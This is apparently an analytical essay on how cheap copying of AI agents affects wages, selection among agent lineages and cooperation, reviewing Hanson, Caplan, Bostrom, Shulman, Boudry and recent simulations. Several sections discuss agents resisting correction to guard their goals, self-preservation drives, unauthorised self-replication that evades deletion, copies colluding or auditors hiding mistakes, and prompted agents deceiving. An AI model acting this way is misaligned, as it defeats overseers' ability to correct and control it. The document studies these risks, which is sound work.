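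This argument assumes that people in the zone don't need anything that the AGI economy also uses. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if they have to compete for finite resources such as land, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of these. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. The same happens in the worked example, although workers who own no land are worse off. The wages of the first 100 workers fall from 500 to 100, but resource owners gain 2,000, so the combined income of the two groups rises from 1,000 to 2,600.

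In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that rare minerals could limit growth whatever AGI can do. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation and might lose by going further. They doubt that computing power will keep getting cheaper so quickly. For ordinary processors, the annual improvement in performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If the cost of running AI stops falling, the wage that copying leads to will stop falling too.

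The speed of copying affects how suddenly people lose income. According to Restrepo, wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds back the transition. If the limit is instead what AI can do, there is spare computing power, and wages in an occupation drop abruptly once AI can do every task in it. Cheap copying makes such a drop more likely, because a second agent doesn't need time to learn the job.

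In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan expects shortages to appear much earlier. Hanson's book assumes that an economy of brain emulations, or ems, would double in size every month. Caplan calls this the book's craziest claim and says that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, from zoning rules to natural resources. Hanson responds in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry took off, and that the first places to remove such obstacles would have a great advantage.

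Caplan is probably right about the monthly doubling, but bottlenecks do not necessarily protect wages. In the worked example, if resources are halved to 50, the wage falls to 1 with 1,250 agents instead of 2,500. Only a bottleneck in the chips or electricity that the agents run on would delay the fall.

Nearer-term forecasts are much less dramatic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, covers the years up to 2030. In its model, AI automates a growing share of mental work, and displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030, and unemployment rises by about a tenth of a point. A growth model from the research organisation RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, includes an "Agent World" in which agents replicate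 themselves. It suggests that embracing agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points, which would be enormous by historical standards but is far below Hanson's 45%.

### Might agents or their owners stop copying?

Agents could decide not to multiply, as many people decide not to have large families. *The Age of Em* explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organise to avoid competing with each other. If all of them insisted on a comfortable income before making a copy, wages would stay at that level. But copies of a single capable dissenter could fill a whole trade, and those willing to work for little would leave the most descendants.

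Developers and users decide how many of today's agents to run, so the question of whether an agent would agree to be copied hardly arises. Caplan argued similarly about ems on Econlib (2016). He wrote that humans would at first control which brains they copy and the conditions the copies wake up in, and would act out of self-interest unless moral or legal barriers stopped them. An owner who earns more from an agent than it costs to run has the same reason to make copies as Hanson's lawyer, and doesn't have to consider whether a copy's life would be worth living. An agent's reluctance to be copied would protect wages only if the agent had a right to refuse.

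Owners might also limit copying to keep up what their agents earn. If one company controlled all the agents in the worked example, each additional copy would lower what it earned on the others. Its profit would be highest at 625 agents, with a wage of 2, which is still too low for the person who needs 3 to live on. Hanson expected something like this within families of uploads, some of which might centralise decisions about copying to control prices. Competition would lower the wage further. With two companies of equal size, each choosing how many agents to run given the other's choice, the wage would be about 1.33, and with five it would be 1.11.

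### What people would live on

Barnett argues that comparative advantage does not protect human wages, while accepting the common objection that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less of other output to do that work than agents would. This gives both sides a reason to trade, but it does not guarantee that a person will earn enough from trading to buy food.

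Hanson therefore advised his readers in 1994 to own assets besides their ability to work, such as shares, mutual funds and real estate. Caplan later criticised Hanson's book, but he agreed with him about wages. He wrote on Econlib (2011) that pay would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that humans would live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that population growth makes people richer. This is why he later objected to Hanson's description of humans in the age of em as marginalised. He argued that people who own most of the wealth are in charge, even if they do little of the work.

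The slogan describes humans as a group, but many people have few assets beyond their ability to earn a wage, and they would need a share of other people's gains. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects investments, government payments and charity to replace wages, but he warns that people could lose their property through expropriation or revolution.

Caplan also thinks Hanson should worry more about ems seizing human property. Ems that run much faster than humans would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be about 40%. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people would choose the most docile minds to copy. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope rather than a guarantee, and only for the year or two of human time that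 he expects the age of em to last.

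## Which kinds of agents become common when agents can copy themselves?

Caplan expects people to copy the most docile minds, while Hanson expects copying to fill the economy with minds that will work for very little. Both predictions are about selection, the process by which inherited traits become common because their carriers leave more descendants. Selection can make a trait common without anyone intending it. For example, if owners run more copies of agents that flatter them, flattery becomes more common.

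### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements. Individuals must differ (variation), descendants must resemble their ancestors (inheritance), and some variants must leave more descendants than others (unequal reproduction). None of these requirements is specific to living things. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) describes natural selection as a process that works in any material once such minimal conditions hold.

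AI agents meet the inheritance requirement better than any animal does, because a copy can inherit what the original has learned. Ten thousand copies can have what one agent learned the day before.

Variation is less automatic, because exact copies start out identical. Selection cannot favor one over another until someone edits the instructions, retrains the weights or lets the copies build up different memories. Researchers already create variation on purpose. The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts, the written instructions for a model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for improving coding agents. It changes more than the prompt: it picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems.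 Genetic mutations are random and seldom useful, but a language model can propose changes that are likely to help, so one generation of agents could improve more than one generation of animals.

Users run some agents by the thousand and abandon others, so agents reproduce at unequal rates. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the equations of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. It assumes that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow.

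Most copies today also leave no descendants. When a subagent ends, the next one starts from the developer's template and inherits nothing from the last. Ten thousand agents started this way belong to the same generation, however briefly each one runs. At present, the template is the main thing that evolves, and a generation lasts until the developer replaces it.

### How fast one type can take over

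The replicator equation describes how the share of each type in a population changes. For separate generations, it is:

new share = old share × (descendants per member of the type ÷ average descendants per member of the whole population)

For continuous change, the equation is dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by each type's share. A type gains share as long as it multiplies faster than the average. As it becomes common, the average rises towards its own growth rate, so its advance slows.

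Suppose that one type of agent makes up 1% of a population and leaves two descendants per generation, while every other agent leaves one. The ratio of that type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every generation, so the two groups are equal in size when 2ⁿ = 99, after about 6.6 generations. That takes about 166 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as it does for humans, but only about a week if a generation lasts a day.

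| Descendants compared with the rest | Generations from 1% to half | With 25-year generations | With one-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 6.6 | 166 years | 1 week |
| 10% more | 48 | 1,200 years | 7 weeks |
| 1% more | 462 | 11,500 years | 15 months |

Starting from a smaller share doesn't delay this much. Epoch AI's low estimate is that the hardware could run 33 million frontier agents. If one of them had the twofold advantage, it and its copies would make up half the population after 25 generations. The faster type can spread even when the chips are full and the population can't grow, by taking over capacity that other agents were using.

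The example generously assumes that a generation lasts one day. That requires somebody, or the agents themselves, to decide every day which agents to copy, and the copies must inherit whatever gave their parents the advantage. If only a template evolves, and a developer revises it once a month, the same takeover lasts more than half a year. The example also assumes that the advantage stays constant, but Hanson's contract lawyer loses part of her advantage with every copy, because the copies compete for the same clients.

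### Fast-growing human groups

Hanson says the Hutterites averaged nine children per family for a century, which is a larger advantage than the one in the example. If all nine children survived, stayed and married within the group, each couple would produce four and a half couples in the next generation. If neighbouring couples had two children each, a group that started at 1% of the population would reach half in about three generations.

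The Amish, a related religious group in North America, have grown from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today, doubling about every twenty years. They are still only about 0.12% of the population of the United States. If they kept doubling at that rate while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, they would be half the population in a little under 200 years. This shows how a small group can come to matter after enough generations, but it isn't a forecast, because their family size and way of life probably wouldn't survive an 800-fold increase.

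Children can leave such groups, however. If each couple has six children and all of them stay, the group triples every generation. If 15% leave, it still grows about 2.5-fold, but if two thirds leave, it stops growing. Those who stay can also choose to have fewer children, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since the middle of the twentieth century. A copied agent has no childhood in which to pick up other views. Hanson argued that copying transmits values much more reliably than upbringing does, so ideas from outside the family would interfere less.

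Unlike the members of a human family, exact copies also share every weakness, so a customer who catches one making a serious mistake has a reason to drop them all. Selection among exact copies can change how common each lineage is, but a new kind of agent appears only when somebody or something alters a copy.

### Values that few would choose

Hanson thought the uploads willing to work for the lowest wages would dominate soon after copying began. He expected lenders to speed this up by looking for candidates with extreme and pliable values, since copies of those candidates would be the most likely to repay a loan.

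Hanson expected selection over many generations to favour whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, including further copies, rather than copying as much as possible. Uploads that make copies because they enjoy the company would multiply at first, then lose ground to lineages that only made copies that earned more than they cost. Leisure would survive to the extent that it made an upload more productive. The desire for children, which he considered perhaps the hardest to change, would be expensive to satisfy when a trained adult copy is available at once.

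Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose that starting a copy costs 1, and the copy has a one in ten chance of earning 20 before its money runs out. A lineage that starts 100 copies spends 100 and gets back about 200, but about 90 of the copies are shut down. Uploads who see each shutdown as a death will turn the opportunity down. Others might compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. They would have twice as much money to spend on the next round of copies, so Hanson expected their more relaxed attitude to spread.

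The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more alarmed by this kind of process in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He described uploads that hand over their mental tasks one by one to standard software modules that work better, until perhaps no conscious mind is left. He also considered a future in which minds remain conscious but do nothing but work. Music, humour and play may have spread among humans partly because they advertise health and talent, and agents that can prove their abilities more easily would gain nothing from them. Groups without such pastimes would outcompete groups that kept them, so he thought only a single decision-maker for the whole world could reliably steer evolution toward a better outcome.

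In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In his argument, the selection comes from competition between companies and between armies, so it doesn't require agents to own money or want copies of themselves. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the less scrupulous agent will sometimes make more profit, and its owner will run more copies of it. If two agents are equally useful, the one that is harder to switch off will tend to stay in use longer.

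*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also objects to unregulated evolution on political grounds, saying it would override the values of governments and electorates with "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". The short run matters even if Hanson is right about the long run. Reckless copiers may eventually go bankrupt, but with one-day generations and a twofold reproductive advantage, they could grow from 1% of all agents to half within a week, and by then they might be able to change the rules.

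These arguments are theoretical, and the closest thing to an experiment used much simpler software. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no human choosing the winners. Parasites evolved that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Boudry, who is sceptical that evolution among AIs will lead to doom, accepts Tierra as a case of real Darwinian evolution. But Tierra's first program had only 80 instructions, and the simulation is no guide to how quickly anything similar would happen among agents that cost money to run.

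### An underclass of compliant copies

Employers who offer human workers terrible terms run out of applicants. If one worker in a thousand would accept sixteen-hour days for bare subsistence, a city with 100,000 workers has 100 such people, and an employer who needs 10,000 must offer something better. With software, the employer needs only one willing worker and can run 10,000 copies of it, each as willing as the original. Everyone else's refusals no longer pressure the employer to improve the terms.

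Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they don't consider consent a reliable protection when market demand can lead to one unusually compliant mind being copied into what they call "an enormous exploited underclass". Profit-seeking firms and states may also lack the sympathy that parents usually feel for their children, so Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be good enough.

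Hanson considered much the same outcome and saw little wrong with it from the copies' point of view. He reasoned that an upload that chooses many poor copies over one rich one is following its preferences, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. The dispute is over how much a mind's agreement counts when employers picked that mind, or developers designed it, because it would agree. For Bostrom and Shulman, a mind's approval of having been created would not justify making it if its life would probably be miserable. Their position seems stronger for designed minds, whose approval mainly shows that the design worked, than for an upload who was a free adult before the first copy and understood the terms.

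Exploitation also requires a victim whose life can go well or badly. If agents have no experiences, copying the most compliant one harms none of the copies, but it still undercuts people and agents who hold out for better terms.

### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection by people with foresight works differently from selection in the wild. By choosing which animals breed, farmers have made cattle and dogs easier to live with over many generations. Similarly, companies, regulators and customers want helpful, obedient AI systems, and an agent that resists its users will have few successors. Boudry adds that developers retrain a model when they find deceptive behaviour, so deception currently makes a lineage less likely to continue. He also cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that models have scored better on tests of alignment (how well their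 behaviour fits what people intend) as competition has increased.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels study AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn of a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

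They see a flaw in the comparison with farm animals. Breeders selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, whereas a coding agent that works for hours unsupervised and finds security holes has many of the skills it would need to escape. Boudry is right that skill doesn't supply a motive, but selection can favor escape without one if agents that happen to slip past a control end up with more copies than those that don't.

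More people are also gaining control over breeding, because users of open models can modify them and share the results. Boudry quotes the objection by Müller and his co-authors that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and that breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, as they have with dogs. But this variety depends on their aims differing, and users of very different products may all reward flattery. Boudry himself describes today's systems as sycophantic. He attributes such harm to people, as with the design of addictive cigarettes, and says that calling it evolution is misleading. The distinction helps in assigning blame, but either way AI systems can end up with a trait that few users would have asked for.

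Breeders can also be mistaken about what they are selecting. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that developers judge complex systems by their behaviour in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that fails badly once in a million tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 test tasks without such a failure. If its developer then ran 33 million copies that each did one task a day, about 33 of them would fail badly every day.

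### Would agents protect their own goals?

Agents might resist selection by preventing their copies from changing. An agent that wants something has a reason to make sure its copies want the same thing, because a successor with other goals would not pursue it. *The Selfish Machine* quotes a related claim from 2008 by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation unless they are explicitly built not to. Software agents could check their copies easily, since comparing two files is quick and shows any difference. A lineage that checked every copy could in principle keep its values unchanged for thousands of generations.

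But goal-guarding would only prevent change within a lineage. In the worked example, the type that starts at 1% takes over even though neither type changes. Goal-guarding would preserve a mixture of values only if the lineages reproduced at similar rates, or if enough of them agreed to hold back the fastest. It would preserve bad values as effectively as good ones. It would also weaken the breeders, because an agent that guards its goals has a reason to resist its developer's corrections. A guarded lineage could also fall behind rivals that accept useful changes, unless it could update its skills without changing its goals.

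### Copies that escape the breeders

Boudry's reassurance applies only while people control reproduction. He thinks it is plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and he supports measures against it. Müller and colleagues believe the danger is closer. They cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit instruction, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say the behaviour could enable uncontrolled evolution.

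Trying to remove such copies would itself select for those that escape removal. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, compares this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running. In each generation, every copy makes ten new ones and then stops running, and defenders delete 99% of the new copies. One of the original million has a modification that lets half of its descendants escape deletion.

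| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,125 |

After three generations, the defenders have removed nearly 99.9% of the population and appear to be winning. Two generations later, the population is growing almost fivefold per generation, and nearly all of it is resistant. The defenders would have to delete more than 90% of the resistant copies to make them die out too.

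The HUN-REN Centre reports a recommendation that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, absolute and complete. The example doesn't support a standard quite that strict. Deleting 99% of the copies would have eliminated the lineage if one copy hadn't been modified, so imperfect control can work if defenders act while the copies are few and nearly identical. Such control becomes much less dependable once there are millions of copies and each can alter itself.

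Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. He notes that some computer viruses already rewrite their own code, and that decades of conflict between virus writers and defenders have not ended in catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the others. The record of computer viruses is evidence for his view, but those viruses could not earn money to rent servers, or study a defence and design a way around it, and an escaped agent might do both.

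Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines both a model's abilities and the whole system around it. Based on Lewontin's requirements, such a test could measure how much the copies differ, how much they inherit, and who decides which of them to copy again. An office assistant that starts subagents from a fixed template would score low. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions, passes them on and pays for its successors' servers would score high, even if it ran on the same model.

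## Does cheap copying help or hurt cooperation among agents?

In a single encounter of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by cheating, and selection favours agents that earn more. Cheap copying can help cooperation, because an agent may have a reason to treat a copy of itself well, but it can also hurt, because an agent that has cheated a stranger can return as a new copy that nobody recognises. Much of the evidence, which comes from evolutionary theory, game theory, simulations and animals, suggests that cooperation depends on whether agents can tell whom they are dealing with.

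### Why a copy might help a copy

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. According to Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads if

r × B > C

Here C is the number of descendants the helper gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same tendency from a shared ancestor. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so selection favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two descendants for each one the helper loses. Relatedness between exact copies is 1, so selection favours any help that gives the recipient more descendants than the helper loses.

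How much agents value each other's points makes a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent values the other's points at r times its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3r and defecting is worth 5, since the cheated partner gets 0, so cooperating is better if r is above 2/3. Siblings (r = 1/2) would still cheat each other, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating only 4.5. Exact copies (r = 1) would cooperate, because cooperating is worth 6. They would cooperate even with a partner that defects, because 0 + 5 beats 1 + 1.

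Hamilton's rule predicts which tendencies spread over many generations. It doesn't imply that two copies of a present-day model will be kind to each other, because developers choose which agents to copy, mostly for qualities other than kindness. Even when kindness between copies produces extra descendants, the lineage doesn't grow if all the chips are in use and they displace other members of the lineage.

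### Copies as a single organism

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies of one brain emulation could form a superorganism, a group whose members accept their own deletion when it serves the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups with social insects.

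Shulman's argument rests partly on productivity. A person's output varies a great deal with tiredness and boredom. An emulation's owner could save its state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Owners could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape this treatment. Once competition had pushed wages down to running costs, even a modest productivity advantage would let lineages that accepted the treatment outbid the others for hardware, so Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated population.

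The argument also holds that copies of one saved state can trust each other, because they start with the same motives, which somebody can test exhaustively before making more. Their values might drift apart as they have different experiences, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced with fresh copies of the original state. Any number of copies could then work towards a common goal without courts or contracts. For example, a lineage with a valuable skill could limit its numbers to keep its pay high, which Hanson's contract lawyers can't easily do because they compete with each other.

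Today's subagents already end when their task is done, without anyone having to persuade them. They usually cooperate because one user has given each of them part of the same job. It is harder to say what happens when copies work for different people.

### Programs that read each other's code

Selfish agents can also cooperate if each can inspect the other's code before acting. Suppose that two owners each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and that both submit this one:

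*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Each program sees that the other is identical to itself and cooperates, so both owners get 3 points. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, even though the two will never meet again and don't care about each other. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

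This version is fragile because one extra space in either program would make both defect. Researchers have therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove certain facts about the other program's behaviour, however its code is written.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models handle such games. They first asked models to read the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict, from the code alone, whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' telltale names were hidden, and 84% when every other name in the code was scrambled too.

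Agents then wrote programs for two games and rewrote them over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to earn as much as possible without deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to earn as much as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards.

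Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes: all honest cooperators or all deceivers. In the other game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain earners took over. Reading the code made cooperation possible, but whether it lasted depended on the starting mix and the game.

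Real agents are much harder to read than a page of Python, because nobody can predict what a model will do in a negotiation by inspecting the billions of numbers in its weights. An agent would also have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. Exact copies can check that they match by comparing files without understanding them, but they have to compare instructions and memory as well as weights.

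### Same weights, different goals

Two copies with the same weights, instructions and memory will make the same choice if they face the same situation and nothing in the process is random. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will therefore either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 each. Some philosophers conclude that both should cooperate. Others object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each still gains by defecting. The dispute matters less in practice because copies that deal with each other usually have different jobs, and so different instructions.

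Copies of the same agent can have opposing goals. A buyer and a seller, for example, might each hire a copy to get them the best price. Copying also doesn't turn a selfish goal into a shared one. If an agent wants as much money as possible in its own account, copying it produces two agents that want money in different accounts. Shulman pointed out that an emulation that cares only about its own future selves could avoid this problem. Because it cares about all of them, it would want to change its values before copying itself so that its descendants care about each other.

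Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that instructions strongly affected cooperation. They asked three models to write "collective" or "selfish" strategies for social dilemmas. One was the public goods game, in which each player can pay into a pot that the game doubles and divides equally among everyone. Across all the situations tested in that game, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%, although the same weights produced both. Groups made up mostly of selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini earned close to the lowest total the game allows. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, all the agents also ran on one model, Kimi K2, and a sentence or two of instructions made some of them deceive the others.

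### Unity against outsiders

Copies that share a goal can be a problem for everyone else. An auction with ten bidders is hardly competitive if eight of them are copies working to help the same bidder win. An auditor that is a copy of the agent it audits may overlook the same mistakes the agent did, or hide mistakes on purpose.

Suppose that members of one lineage cooperate with each other and cheat everyone else, while outsiders can't recognise them and cooperate with everybody. If the lineage makes up 10% of the population and agents meet at random, its members average 4.8 points per encounter and outsiders average 2.7. If outsiders learn to recognise members and cheat them in return, members average 1.2 and outsiders 2.8. But once the lineage exceeds half the population, its members earn more than outsiders even when outsiders recognise them, because most of their encounters are with each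 other.

Shulman saw the same danger on a much larger scale. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one loyal mind, and replace each copy before its views changed. It might have enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. He wrote that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

He also imagined a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who value their lives would not accept that risk. A superorganism could replace its losses by running new copies on captured hardware, so it would consider those deaths no worse than routine deletion. Agents willing to sacrifice themselves for each other may therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than selfish ones.

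### Cheaters who return as strangers

Agents that don't care about each other can still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because a cheater loses future business. That requires the victim to recognise the cheater. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when changing identity is free, as it was on much of the early Internet. They mention a woman who made up stories of illness and abuse in online support groups. Each time a group found her out, she started again in another.

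A copy can play the same trick, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much harm this does. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the game from the earlier table. The discount factor, d, is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. If agents value future points fully but the relationship may end, d is the chance of another round. An agent that always cooperates expects 3 points per round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total.

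An agent that defects gets 5 now. With probability 1 − s, its victim recognises it and defects forever, so that both get 1 per round. With probability s, the defector escapes by returning as an unknown copy that then cooperates and gets 3 per round. Defecting doesn't pay if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d × [3s + (1 − s)]/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 5d + d(1 + 2s), which simplifies to

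d ≥ 2/(4 − 2s)

| Chance of escape (s) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Average length of relationship needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 101 rounds |
| 1 | 1 (no cooperation) | No length is enough |

The threshold is the same for an agent that cheats again after every escape. If half of all cheaters escape, relationships need to last an average of only three rounds instead of two. Cooperation becomes very difficult only when nearly all cheaters escape, so even a modest chance of tracing a copy to its lineage would help a great deal among agents that expect to deal with each other for a long time.

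Tracing could have an even larger effect if victims held the whole lineage responsible. Suppose that n copies each have their own partner, that all the partners defect forever if they catch one copy cheating, and that each copy cares about the lineage's total earnings. The threshold then falls to 1/(1 + n(1 − s)). With 100 copies and a 50% chance of escape, it is 0.02, so cheating one partner would almost never be worthwhile. But a lineage that coordinates could cheat all 100 partners in the same round. Its gain would be 100 times as large, while its expected loss would only double, because the chance of being caught would rise from 50% to almost 100%. The threshold would rise to about 0.5, the same as for a single agent that is always caught.

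### The price that newcomers pay

If people can't tell a newcomer from a cheater with a new name, they have reason to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick modelled this with a large population whose members are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In every round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

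Cooperation survives in this model if newcomers "pay their dues", which means they cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. A cheater that changed its name would have to go through this again, so it is better off keeping its old name and behaving well. If 10% of players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of these encounters for the deterrent to work.

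This distrust also hurts honest newcomers. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when players stay ten rounds on average and about 14% when they stay four, so short-lived copies would suffer more than long-lived ones. The model assumes a constant population. If the number of agents doubled every round, half of them would be newcomers at any time, and the distrust would affect many more encounters.

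Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does significantly better than distrusting newcomers until they earn a good reputation, when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Full cooperation is possible in theory if everyone threatens to defect forever as soon as anybody cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

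An entry fee for each new name can replace distrust of newcomers. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cheater that always escapes under a new name gains 2 points now, so a fee of 2/d in the next round removes the profit, where d is the weight given to next-round points. If d is 0.9, the fee is about 2.2 points. But a fee high enough to stop rich cheaters can also keep out poor but honest players. A fee per copy would have the same problem, since a large company could easily afford it and a small one might not.

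Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each setting, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. Encryption would keep even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Players could then cooperate with newcomers who had such a pseudonym and distrust everyone else. With AI agents, the pseudonym would probably have to belong to the person or company behind them, because an agent that was copied could otherwise claim a second one.

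### Experiments with language-model agents

Recent simulations suggest that selection can favour cooperation among language-model agents in some conditions and destroy it in others. Willis and colleagues had three models each write 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The first was a public goods game. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that grew back only if they left enough of it. Players could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones.

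The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After playing, each user compared results with another user picked at random, and was more likely to adopt the other user's choices if that user had earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the group could earn and 100% is the highest.

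| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Collective users in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Group size matters partly because of the games' payoffs. A player who puts 1 point into the public pot gets 0.5 back in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to competition between groups. If 40% of users are collective, about 1 in 39 groups of 4 will consist entirely of collective users, and such groups can do well enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 will practically never be all collective. Even when every member of a group of 64 used a collective strategy written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the group achieved only half the possible welfare from the shared resource.

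Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) got more encouraging results from pairs. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in response to three styles of prompt. The strategies played each other in 1,000-round matches with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with successful types replacing others until only one type was left. Each condition had 500 runs.

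When the types started in equal numbers, cooperators won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the runs. Even when they started with 8 of the 12 places (67%), they won less than 67% of the runs.

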